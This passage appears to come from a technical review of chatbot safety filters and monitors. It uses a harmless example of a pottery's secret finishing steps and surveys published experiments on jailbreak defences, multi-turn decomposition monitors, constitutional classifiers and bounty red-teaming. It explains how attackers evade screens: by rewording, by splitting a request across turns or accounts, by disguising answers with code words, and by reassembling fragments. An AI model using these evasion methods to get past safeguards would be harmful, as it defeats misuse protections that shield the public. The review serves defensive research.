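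None of these measures directly records whether the attacker obtained the prohibited fact. A judge that did could reuse the blanked-out triples from the leakage test described earlier. It would read the answer together with any decoding instructions from the conversation, try to fill in the missing object, and check the result against the library entry. It would count a correct recipe as a successful attack even if it was encoded, and would not count a false one.

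The judge that labels outputs as harmful or harmless must not use the same embedding distance as the screen. Otherwise, any paraphrase far enough from the library to pass the screen would also be labeled harmless, and the screen would seem perfect no matter how many harmful outputs it let through. A strong language model that sees the whole conversation is a better judge, with people checking a sample of its decisions.

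### What static attacks can show

PAIR, TAP and GCG adjust a prompt until the target model complies, so they are adaptive attacks on the model. They become static attacks on a filter when a researcher collects the finished prompts and then replays them against the filter. A static test can expose a weak defence with little effort. GuardrailAgent missed between 23% and 30% of PAIR prompts, depending on the model, and an attacker who took the filter into account would probably get at least as large a share past it.

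Good results on static attacks are harder to interpret. KG-DF's attack success rates of zero are reported as whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per test. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit, which applies only to attacks of the kind tested. Liu and colleagues describe no attempt to mislead the keyword extractor or to write a request whose nearest triple comes from the general-knowledge part of the library.

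Chang and colleagues attacked their own filter adaptively, but only at the prompt stage. A language model replaced words in each of the 1,440 prompts for ChatGLM3-6B with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until the prompt no longer matched the library of stored jailbreaks. This worked for 232 prompts (16.1%). The rest of the prompt check, which looks for known techniques rather than known wordings, stopped all but 48 of those, and only 20 (1.4% of the 1,440) jailbroke the model. The original prompts succeeded more often, at 4.9%.

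Rewording defeated the similarity search fairly often, but it also made the attacks less effective. A more determined attacker would also test each rewording against the model and keep only those that still worked, or would use whichever version got through. The synonym attack did neither, and it had no way to evade the check for known techniques. Because it is a modest adaptive attack, its low success rate is only somewhat encouraging.

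There is also less reason to expect this kind of damage on the output side. Rewording a jailbreak prompt can break a trick that depends on its wording, but rewording a fact is much less likely to make it useless. "Pulverised mussels' shells" is as useful to a rival potter as "crushed mussel shell", and the attacker can ask the model to do the rewording. None of the experiments on these six systems tested whether answers could be reworded until they no longer matched a library.

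The protected models also limit what the tests can show. The models used to test GuardrailAgent and KG-DF date almost entirely from 2023, and several have only six or seven billion parameters. Small, old models are easy to jailbreak, which helps a researcher who needs many harmful answers, but they are also poor at following complex instructions to disguise their answers. A screen that works on their plain answers may do worse with a current model, which can use a code or substituted terms throughout a long reply without garbling the content.

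A researcher could test the screen directly with existing technology. They would give a current model a few hundred invented secrets, add the corresponding triples to the library, and use harmless questions about the same subjects to set the threshold. An attacking model would then generate plain, paraphrased and disguised requests for each secret, and revise them based on which answers the screen blocked. Recall after the first attempt would measure the screen's performance against static attacks. The fall in recall over the next 20 or 50 attempts would show how much of that performance depended on the attacker not knowing about the screen.

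## Experiments on knowledge split across turns

Most of the attacks so far tried to get the prohibited content in a single answer. An attacker can also collect it in pieces over several turns, and a screen that checks each answer separately keeps no record of what the user already has.

Suppose the pottery has a secret method for finishing pots. The pottery rinses a pot in rainwater, dries it on oat straw, rubs it with lamb's wool, rests it for nine days, coats it in beeswax and warms it beside a bread oven. The reference library stores these steps as six triples. Several steps are common in other crafts, so the screen blocks only answers that match at least three triples. In the table, a customer asks for two steps at a time. The running total counts the steps in the new answer plus those the customer has already received.

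| Answer | Steps in it | Matches in this answer | Rule per answer | Running total | Rule on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rainwater, oat straw | 2 | passes | 2 | passes |
| 2 | lamb's wool, nine days' rest | 2 | passes | 4 | blocked |
| 3 | beeswax, bread oven | 2 | passes | 4 | blocked |

The customer gets the whole procedure under the per-answer rule, but under the running count the screen blocks the second answer, so the customer gets at most two steps.

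### The price of a running count

Blocking on a single match would also stop this customer, but it would block many ordinary answers too. Suppose each of the six steps appears in 1% of the chatbot's ordinary answers about pottery, independently of the others. A one-match rule would then block 5.9% of those answers, including advice to a beginner who wants to wax a flowerpot. A rule that requires three matches in the same answer would block about one in 50,000.

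A running count loses much of that advantage because harmless matches add up too. At the same rates, 1.4% of honest users would reach three different matches within ten answers, and about 45% would within fifty. The operator could make the count expire after a while, but a patient attacker could then wait until it does.

Paraphrase also weakens the count, as it does the distance rule. A customer who asks for one step at a time gets up to two steps the screen detects, plus every step it misses. If the screen detects 80% of the steps, the customer gets an average of about 3.2 of the six. If it detects half, the average is about 4.9. Asking again in other words would raise both figures.

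The number of chats or accounts needed also depends on whether the screen counts matches per conversation or per account. A per-conversation count resets to zero whenever the customer opens a new chat, so the customer can collect all six steps in three chats. Counting per account forces the customer to open three accounts instead. In general, collecting a procedure of $n$ triples under a limit of $k$ matches takes $n/(k-1)$ accounts, rounded up. Lowering the limit from three matches to two would raise the number of accounts from three to six, but would cause many more false alarms.

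### Reading the conversation as it unfolds

An operator can have a language model read the conversation and judge where it is heading, instead of counting matches. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026) test this in *Cognitive Firewall*. They put a small model, Qwen3 8B, between the user and the chatbot and have it make up to four separate judgements per turn, which they call gates. The intent gate assesses what a full answer would enable the user to do. The context gate checks for claims of authority, such as a user posing as the chatbot's developer. The consistency gate checks the whole transcript for gradual escalation or a harmful task split into pieces. These three run before the chatbot answers, and an output gate then checks the answer. One bad verdict blocks the turn, so harmless messages can't offset it. The system has no reference library and relies entirely on the small model's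 judgement of what is harmful.

The tests used three sets of 50 multi-turn attacks on a Mistral model. In the Crescendo set, the user starts innocently and escalates. In the ActorAttack set, the user splits the objective into harmless-looking questions, so this set is the closest to split disclosure. People wrote the third set by hand. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column shows the share of 120 safe but dangerous-sounding XSTest questions that each system refused.

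| Defence | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Human-written | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 74 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (each message alone) | 0 | 36 | 38 | 3 |
| Granite Guardian (each message alone) | 0 | 20 | 26 | 21 |
| THRD-style monitor (one score per conversation) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Cognitive Firewall | 0 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Firewall without its consistency gate | 0 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
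| Firewall without its output gate | 4 | 16 | 32 | 2 |

Llama Guard 3 did not help on the ActorAttack set. The rise from 30% to 36% is three conversations, so it is probably noise. Cognitive Firewall did far better, but the last two rows suggest that checking the whole conversation was not the main reason. Removing the gate that checks individual answers let through many more attacks than removing the gate that checks the whole conversation.

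Without the consistency gate, 28 more of the 150 multi-turn attacks went unblocked, but only two more produced an answer that the judge called harmful. In the other 26, the gate may have been unnecessary, or it may have kept the attacker from collecting something dangerous in pieces. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because the judge graded each answer separately and counted an attack as successful only if at least one answer was harmful by itself. If a customer got all six finishing steps across three innocuous answers, the attack would count as a failure. The attack success rates are therefore weak evidence about split disclosure in which each answer is harmless by itself, even though two of the test sets consist of attacks that proceed gradually.

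Guida and colleagues report several other limits. The judge was a larger Qwen model, so it may miss the same things the firewall misses. They developed the gates' prompts on the first conversations of each test set, though a run on fresh conversations gave similar results (0%, 4% and 14%). They rebuilt the THRD-style monitor from a published description, without one of its parts. With 50 conversations per set, each conversation changes the success rate by two percentage points, and over five runs the rate for human-written attacks was 11% ± 8 percentage points.

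For an operator, the most serious gap is the false-positive rate. XSTest consists of single questions, and the consistency gate doesn't run on a user's first message, so the 8% doesn't measure how often that gate would interrupt a long, innocent conversation. The firewall also needs three or four model calls per turn, and Guida and colleagues did not measure the delay. They also wrote 20 new attacks aimed at the gates' weak points, five for each. The firewall stopped 18, and both attacks that got through split up the task.

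### A monitor that waits for drift

Another approach gives every turn a suspicion score and adds up the scores. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audit a monitor of this kind, based on *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues. By the auditors' account, that earlier paper proposes checking the accumulated conversation after every turn and stopping it once the estimated probability of harm passes a tuned threshold. It reported a 93% defence success rate on its own benchmark, DecomposedHarm.

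The original design leaves open how to add up the evidence, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a classical rule called CUSUM, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a process goes wrong. Each turn $i$ gets a number $\ell_i$. It is positive if the turn's score is more typical of harmful conversations and negative if it is more typical of harmless ones. The running total is

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0,$$

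and the monitor stops the conversation when $G_i$ reaches a threshold $h$. If $h$ is 3 and four polite turns score −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, the total goes 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6, and nothing happens. The rule is provably close to the fastest possible for a given rate of false alarms, but only if the scores drift upwards once an attack begins.

For the audit, Pratap and colleagues ran 1,000 four-turn conversations with each of six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. Of the 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor raised an alarm in 306 of those, a recall of 12.1%. It also raised an alarm in 523 (15.1%) of the other 3,474 conversations. Flagging the same number of conversations at random would have caught slightly more of the jailbreaks.

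Some of the "false" alarms in the 15.1% may have been correct warnings about attacks that the model resisted. Pratap and colleagues call these conversations clean, but their description of the test implies that all 6,000 were attempted attacks. This would explain why Gemma 4, which gave in to only 21.0% of the attacks, set off the most alarms (26.8%), while DeepSeek-R1, which gave in to 75.7%, set off alarms in 12.7%. If a resistant model forces the attacker to be blunter, its conversations may well look more suspicious.

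The low recall doesn't refute the 93% either. The auditors used their own version of the monitor, and they suggest that the pieces in the original benchmark were more suspicious individually than the role-play and persona attacks in theirs. The published recall also pools two scorers, one based on keywords and one on a language model, each used for half of the conversations. Keywords would miss politely worded requests for the same reasons they miss paraphrases, so the language model alone may have done better. The audit also formally defines the monitor as working from the user's messages rather than the chatbot's answers.

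The DeepSeek model had refused all 100 of the audit's single-turn attacks, so those tests did not predict how it would handle a conversation. Single-question tests of a screen may predict its handling of conversations just as poorly.

CUSUM and a count of matched triples also behave differently when an attacker pads the conversation with small talk. Each harmless turn moves the CUSUM total back towards zero, while the match count never falls. Keeping the count seems right for this purpose, since a customer who has learned about the rainwater and the oat straw doesn't forget them during small talk. But because the count never falls, 45% of honest users also reach the limit within fifty answers.

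### Following a user between conversations

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time misses an attacker who asks for each piece in a new chat. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. Their attacker asks a well-guarded model harmless-looking questions, then uses a small unguarded model to combine the answers. The prohibited answer exists only on the attacker's computer, where no output screen can check it.

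To measure whether splitting questions across turns works, the researchers needed questions that leading models refuse and small models get wrong. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions in biology, along with some in cybersecurity. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. Ordinary jailbreaks raised this to 18.7% at best, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting raised it from 3.0% to 46.0%, about the same as the best jailbreak. Some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, since the questions are multiple-choice, but guessing can't explain why splitting worked so much better than jailbreaks on GPT-5. The answer key also relies on agreement between three models rather than on experts.

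The pieces were also hard to recognise. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could distinguish pieces of prohibited questions from pieces of similar questions that models normally answer. Its AUROC was 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.71 for jailbreak prompts. Fine-tuning it on a fifth of the data, which included the same kind of attacks as the test, raised the scores to 0.76 for pieces and 0.89 for jailbreak prompts. The test was demanding because its harmless questions came from a collection about hazardous biology.

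Brown and colleagues therefore tried to judge users instead of prompts. A classifier that read a user's latest messages (fewer than 100, because of its input limit) worked well when half of them were harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of its input by asking harmless questions. The improved version uses the fine-tuned Llama Guard to score every prompt and stores each user's 30 most suspicious ones, however old they are. A model then reads these together and labels the user as harmful or benign, and users labeled harmful lose access.

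Judging users in this way raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller fine-tuned Llama Guard. Evidently it takes a fairly capable model to connect scattered hints. The method requires storing only up to 30 prompts per user and making one more model call per message. However, attackers who diluted their questions with enough harmless ones still drove up the false-positive rate for every classifier in the study. The researchers also used artificial users, drawing each one's history of 10 to 400 prompts at random from their collections. Real people return to the same subjects for years, so a toxicologist's 30 most alarming questions might look suspicious even if the work is legitimate.

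Attackers are rare on a public chatbot, so an AUROC of 0.86 is far too low for suspending accounts automatically, though it could help a reviewer decide which accounts to check first.

A running count of matched triples would be a simpler alternative to this buffer. Both keep suspicious items and discard the rest, so harmless questions cannot push out old evidence. The count would have an advantage where the operator knows exactly which steps belong together, because it wouldn't need a model to guess what 30 suspicious questions have in common. Only the buffer can be used where nobody has written the steps down.

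### Facts that follow from their neighbours

So far, each answer in the finishing example has stated at least one library triple outright, but an attacker may not need outright statements. The chatbot's remarks about the seashore and the sacks of mussel shells never stated the secret of Merrow Blue, so a running count of stated triples would have stayed at zero.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of inference works in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, a study of unlearning. They chose 200 triples that a model correctly accepted as true, applied an unlearning method, and checked whether the model still accepted each one. They then asked it about related facts up to three steps away. They gave the facts it still accepted to a second model, o4-mini, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the unlearned triple.

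In one case, the researchers made a model unlearn the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. This left the model with low confidence in that fact, but it retained two related triples, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. From these, o4-mini could infer the unlearned fact. The inference isn't certain, since an owner can buy a building that another firm designed, but a good guess is often enough for an attacker.

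Wei and colleagues scored each unlearning method by how far it reduced the judge's rating, with 1 for complete success and 0 for no effect. Taking the neighbours into account lowered the score by at least 20% in most of their tests and by more than 30% in over half. The score for one method, SCRUB, fell from 0.715 to 0.516 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.211 to 0.033 on Llama 3 8B. Neighbours still helped the inference when the model was only partly confident in them. Three PhD students rated 50 of the cases to check the judge, and their ratings correlated strongly with the judge's. Where the judge rated higher, it was often because the students had overlooked some of the connections in a large set of 50 to 100 supporting triples.

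The few methods that largely prevented the inference did so by damaging the surrounding knowledge. NegGrad+ scored 0.904 on Llama 3 8B with the neighbours included, but the model kept the same answers on only 17.5% of nearby, unrelated facts. Screening would involve a similar trade-off. Adding the supporting triples to the library would block them too, but then the chatbot couldn't say who owns Brookfield Place, which is public information.

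This experiment tested unlearning, and the second model received an organized list of everything relevant that the first model treated as true. An attacker in a live chat would first have to think of the right questions. The result shows that suppressing a single triple usually leaves behind the facts needed to infer it, but the experiment did not measure how often a real attacker would find them.

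### Weighing the pieces

A plain count of matches gives rinsing a pot in rainwater the same weight as the nine days' rest, though any craft book might mention the first and perhaps only people at the pottery know the second. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, offers a more discriminating measure. It scores single answers after the fact and does not block them, but its method for adding up claims that are each public on their own would suit a conversation just as well.

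The method extracts up to ten technical claims from an answer and searches the web and specialist databases for each. A language model then rates how easy each claim is to find in public sources (easy, moderate or hard) and how difficult it would be to combine scattered sources into the claim as the answer presents it (low, medium or high). A rule turns these ratings into a provisional score, and a second model sets the final score from 1 to 4. The second model can give a high score even if every claim is public, provided the answer is the first to assemble them into a workable whole.

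Three PhD-level experts rated answers to 173 questions in the same way, spending about an hour and a half on each answer. Li and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements most. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.775. The method's agreement with the experts was 0.742 with Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, compared with 0.305 when the same model rated the answers directly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.722 and 0.397.

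That is good evidence that checking claims one by one against outside sources works better than asking a model for its overall impression. The searches would be too slow to run before every reply in a live chat, but an operator could run them in advance and store the ratings in the library with the triples. The screen would then only have to look up the ratings.

### What a running record would need

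None of the systems in these experiments counts matched triples, so the following requirements are a matter of analysis rather than test results.

The record needs a rule for partial and unequal matches. One way to write it is to let $s_{a,j}$ be the strength of the match between answer $a$ and library triple $j$, from 0 for none to 1 for a full match, and to give each triple a weight $w_j$. The running total for a procedure of $n$ triples is then

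$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, \max_{a} s_{a,j},$$

where $a$ runs over the answers the user has received and the one under review. Taking the maximum means that ten vague mentions of beeswax count no more than one. Suppose the limit is 3, the two unusual steps (the nine days' rest and the bread oven) weigh 2 each, and the four common ones weigh 0.5 each. A student who learns all four common steps reaches a total of 2 and never notices the screen. A customer who learns both unusual steps would reach 4, so the screen withholds the second of them.

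Weights handle ordinary questions better than a plain count, but somebody has to set them, and partial credit brings back the problem of near neighbours. For example, a sentence about resting a cheese for nine days might earn half a point towards the pottery's secret. If the screen also gives credit for supporting facts, as the work on unlearning suggests it should, the library could grow to dozens of entries per secret, nearly all of them harmless on their own.

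The operator also has to know which answers went to the same person. Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one account, and much of their buffer's value depends on this assumption. It fails when a chatbot works without a login, when an attacker has several accounts, or when an attacker spreads mosaic prompts over several companies' models. Treating several people as one user also causes problems. If a pottery class of 25 shares one login and each student asks two questions, the account receives fifty answers and, at the rates in the earlier example, has a 45% chance of reaching three matches.

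Finally, the operator has to keep a record of what each user has received, and keep it for long enough. The smallest useful record lists the triples and the dates the user received them, which is at most six entries for the finishing procedure. But this record covers only triples that were in the library at the time. If the pottery adds a seventh step next month, the operator can't find out who already has it without the old conversations, and keeping those intrudes much more on everyone's privacy. Even the short record is sensitive, since it is in effect a list of people who have come close to a secret, most of them by accident.

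An expiry date on the record would limit both the intrusion and the build-up of harmless matches. But if the rule were a simple limit of three matches and the record expired after 30 days, a customer could collect two steps at once, two more a month later and the last two a month after that. The value of this two-month delay depends on the secret. It might deter someone acting on impulse, but a rival potter could spend all winter collecting the steps.

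## Red-teaming of trained classifiers and evidence from deployed filters

Trained classifiers have faced much harsher tests than reference-based screens, including thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people are paid to try to break them. Red-teaming resembles a real threat more closely than a fixed set of prompts does, because the attackers know roughly what defense they face and change their approach when it fails.

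### Keeping a model from writing "purple"

A defence can fail because its definition of prohibited output is wrong, or because it doesn't enforce a correct definition. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how much this distinction matters by using a deliberately trivial rule that the model must never write the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether an answer contains "purple", so every failure in this test is a failure of enforcement.

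They trained three small chatbots to avoid the word "purple", using questions that invite it, such as what colour red and blue make. All three then avoided it on every test question. GCG, the automated search for seemingly meaningless strings, found strings that made the chatbots use the word in at least 96.5% of answers. After further training on ten such strings, the chatbots again avoided the word every time, even against new strings that GCG had found using the earlier version of each model. But when GCG searched against the retrained models themselves, they avoided the word at most 8.7% of the time.

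Two filters on the prompt did little better. One reworded each prompt before it reached the model, and the other rejected prompts that looked statistically odd. Both stopped practically all of the static attacks, but between 0% and 37.5% of attacks adapted to them. The adaptive attackers had full access to the models, which most attackers lack. Still, Kim and colleagues point out that research on image recognition had shown for a decade that good results against fixed attacks are a poor guide to how a defence will do against someone who knows about it.

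Checking the finished answer for the string "purple" enforces the rule perfectly, since no prompt can change what the check looks for. A reference-based output screen has the same advantage, because it blocks every answer whose measured distance is below the threshold, however the attacker obtained it. It fails only where the distance test doesn't match what the screen is meant to block. An attacker therefore needs an answer that gives away the recipe without falling within a cosine distance of 0.25 of a library entry. One of the trained chatbots gave a similar answer without being attacked. Asked what red and blue make, it described a colour "intermediate between the two", which obeys the rule and more or less answers the question.

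If a filter and a benchmark's grader share a bad definition of harmful output, the benchmark may not reveal the problem. The DecodingTrust benchmark measures toxicity with Perspective, an automated rater. When Kim and colleagues also used Perspective as an output filter, the measured toxicity of five models fell from between 32% and 92% to zero, which shows only that the rater scores text the same way in both roles. The classifier from another benchmark, HarmBench, worked badly as a filter, rejecting 64.3% of one model's answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions.

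### Training a filter on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each filter starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, the chemistry list permits explaining school chemistry and naming common medicines, and restricts help with obtaining or purifying controlled chemicals.

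A model without safety training writes questions for each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and wraps them in known jailbreak techniques, and a language model generates further attacks. Anthropic fine-tuned two classifiers on the results, one for prompts and one for answers. The classifiers are therefore trained on rewordings, whereas a reference library relies on the embedding model to recognise them. More training data, larger classifiers and more kinds of rewording all generally improved detection.

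The output classifier doesn't wait for a sentence to end. After each word piece, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. It can't take back a cut, so one high estimate settles the matter. The training prepares the classifier for this by gradually replacing the current estimate with the highest one so far:

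$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{s \le t} \sigma(z_s).$$

Here $z_t$ is the raw score at word piece $t$, $\sigma$ converts it to a probability, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier would then learn only from the highest-scoring word piece. Under the finished rule, as in the reference screen, one bad spot is enough to block an answer.

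This classifier receives the answer but not the prompt, so it can't recognise an agreed code word such as "the grey stuff". Sharma and colleagues instead trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

Anthropic ran its red-teaming through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is much less dangerous, because someone without expertise would need help with many steps of making a weapon and couldn't tell a good answer from a bad one.

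The attackers had to get answers to ten questions. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The attackers knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they also learned which answers had passed and could then try once more.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the red-teaming took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the graders required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best attacker got answers to six across all of their reports.

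This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it impractical to deploy. The result shows that a trained filter can withstand a long attack if its operator accepts a very high false-positive rate.

Most of the best reports described attacks that either reworded a harmful question until it sounded innocent or elicited very long answers that scored points through length. Sharma and colleagues argue that these attacks exploited the grading more than the filters, since many high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's. That is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to decide whether a reworded answer still contains the prohibited knowledge.

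Anthropic traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a programming error. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the response, several times the number needed to state the recipe for Merrow Blue. A reference-based screen would be just as vulnerable to this kind of error.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a random tenth of the red-teaming prompts. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. The input classifier lowered the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the successful attacks that got past the input classifier. GuardrailAgent's library of jailbroken answers stopped about 16% at the corresponding point, but it was tested on different attacks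 and wasn't part of a system that refused nearly half of all prompts.

A later version was far more practical. Anthropic trained smaller classifiers on a constitution about chemical weapons and tested them with automated attacks, including some techniques absent from the training data. Attack success fell from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, and the compute needed to answer rose by 23.7%. Human red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking a different system and never tested this one, which had the low refusal rate. With the prototype's broader rules, the same improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

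### Reading the answer with its prompt

Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters fragments of a prohibited request through harmless material, such as computer code, and the model reassembles them. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output filter can decode some disguises on its own, but others look innocent without the prompt.

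Disguising answers also makes the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly in GPQA Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test. Under two attacks that combined fragmented requests with disguised answers, it scored 49% and 32.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so one attack preserved about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the other only about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The lost accuracy would also matter less for a secret like the pottery's, because swapping one noun for another takes no scientific reasoning.

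Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt first and then the answer, in the context of the conversation, as the model writes it. The classifier can therefore take into account the agreement about what "the grey stuff" means. It can also detect many reconstruction attacks once the model starts to answer, because the reassembled fragments often look like a cipher.

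The table compares this classifier with its predecessor and two successors that use less compute. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Compute use is relative to the previous version.

| System | What it judges | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | User traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
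| Previous version | Prompt and answer separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Answer within its conversation | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | The same, after a cheaper check | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Production version | The same, after a check of the model's internal state | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the previous version, but the counts are small. At the previous version's rate, the attackers would have found about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries instead of two, so the difference could be luck. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers, which may by itself explain part of any improvement. Successful attacks on the exchange classifier also took longer. Four attacks on the previous version obtained at least half-detailed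 answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work, while only one attack on the exchange classifier did, after 100 hours.

These rates don't measure recall. Many of the queries would have failed against an unguarded model. The table also omits an attack that got answers to five of eight questions, which an operator protecting a single secret would count as five leaks.

The two-stage version runs a small classifier on every exchange and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one. In the bounty programme, no attack on it obtained answers to all eight questions that were nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. So a bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)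 similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per word piece, compared with eight billion for a separate small language model. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier, and the system averages the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe.

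Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the original rate they would have found between three and four, so the difference could again be due to chance. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. The false-positive rate should be slightly lower because that figure includes any genuine attacks, but a billion queries would still produce about 500,000 refusals.

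Combining the probe with the external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers, apparently because the probe makes different mistakes from the external classifier. An embedding comparison might complement a trained classifier for the same reason. An operator could easily test this by running both on the same attacks and counting how many each one catches that the other misses.

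### Six existing filters

Anthropic tested its own filters, while Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, compared six from various developers: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, InjecGuard, GradSafe (which reads only prompts) and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a judge. They applied ten attack methods to 417 harmful requests across seven chatbots. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as the history of bomb technology instead of instructions for making a bomb.

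The table gives results for three attack methods on Mistral-7B. Without a filter, between 94% and 98% of these attacks succeeded, so nearly every answer contained something a filter should catch. Each cell shows the share of prompts flagged, then the share of answers flagged, except in the last column, which shows the share of the harmless requests that each filter flagged. The study does not break that last figure down by stage.

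| Filter | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 49% / 47% | 73% / 78% | 71% / 34% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 67% / 81% | 87% / 76% | 87% / 69% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 99% / 78% | 100% / 12% | 99% / 20% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 34% / 14% | 28% / 29% | 27% / 33% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 73% / – | 91% / – | 89% / – | 12% |
| o3 | 23% / 86% | 73% / 98% | 99% / 95% | 14% |

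Prompt Guard caught almost every attack at the prompt stage, but it also flagged every harmless request. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack technique they tried can be detected by at least one filter. This is less reassuring because one of those filters is Prompt Guard, which flagged almost everything.

The results for Llama Guard and o3 are more informative. At the answer stage, Llama Guard caught 69–81% of these attacks and flagged 6% of harmless requests, while o3 caught 86–98% and flagged 14%. Those false-positive rates are more than a hundred times the share of traffic that Anthropic's production system refused, but the figures aren't comparable, because most real traffic has nothing to do with prohibited topics and the harmless requests here were all close to one. They therefore better indicate how often a filter would refuse the ceramics teacher.

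Checking the answer helps against CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts the request inside a programming task. On GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 10% of these prompts but 59% of the resulting answers, and Llama Guard flagged 39% of the prompts and 85% of the answers. The pattern reversed for Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually. Llama Guard flagged 95% of those prompts but 11% of the answers. Only 43% of the Crescendo attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, so many of the other answers presumably contained nothing harmful, which explains part of the gap.

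Xin and colleagues did not adapt the published attacks to any of the filters. The Purple Problem suggests that adapted attacks would get through more often. The filters also differed in speed and cost. o3 took about seven seconds to check one conversation, at a cost of about one cent, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds.

### When one suspicious phrase is not enough

Many false positives come from a single alarming term in an innocent text. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, changed the way a probe adds up its evidence to make this less likely. Like Anthropic's production system, their probe reads the model's internal activations and gives each word piece a score. They average these scores over a sliding window of 16 word pieces, pick the eight windows with the highest averages, and train the probe on the mean of those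 eight:

$$z_{\text{seq}} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}_8} \bar z_t,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the average for the window ending at word piece $t$ and $\mathcal{T}_8$ is the set of the eight highest windows. An added penalty discourages isolated spikes in harmless examples. With false positives held at 1%, the method detected 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong earlier probes, by the study's own comparison.

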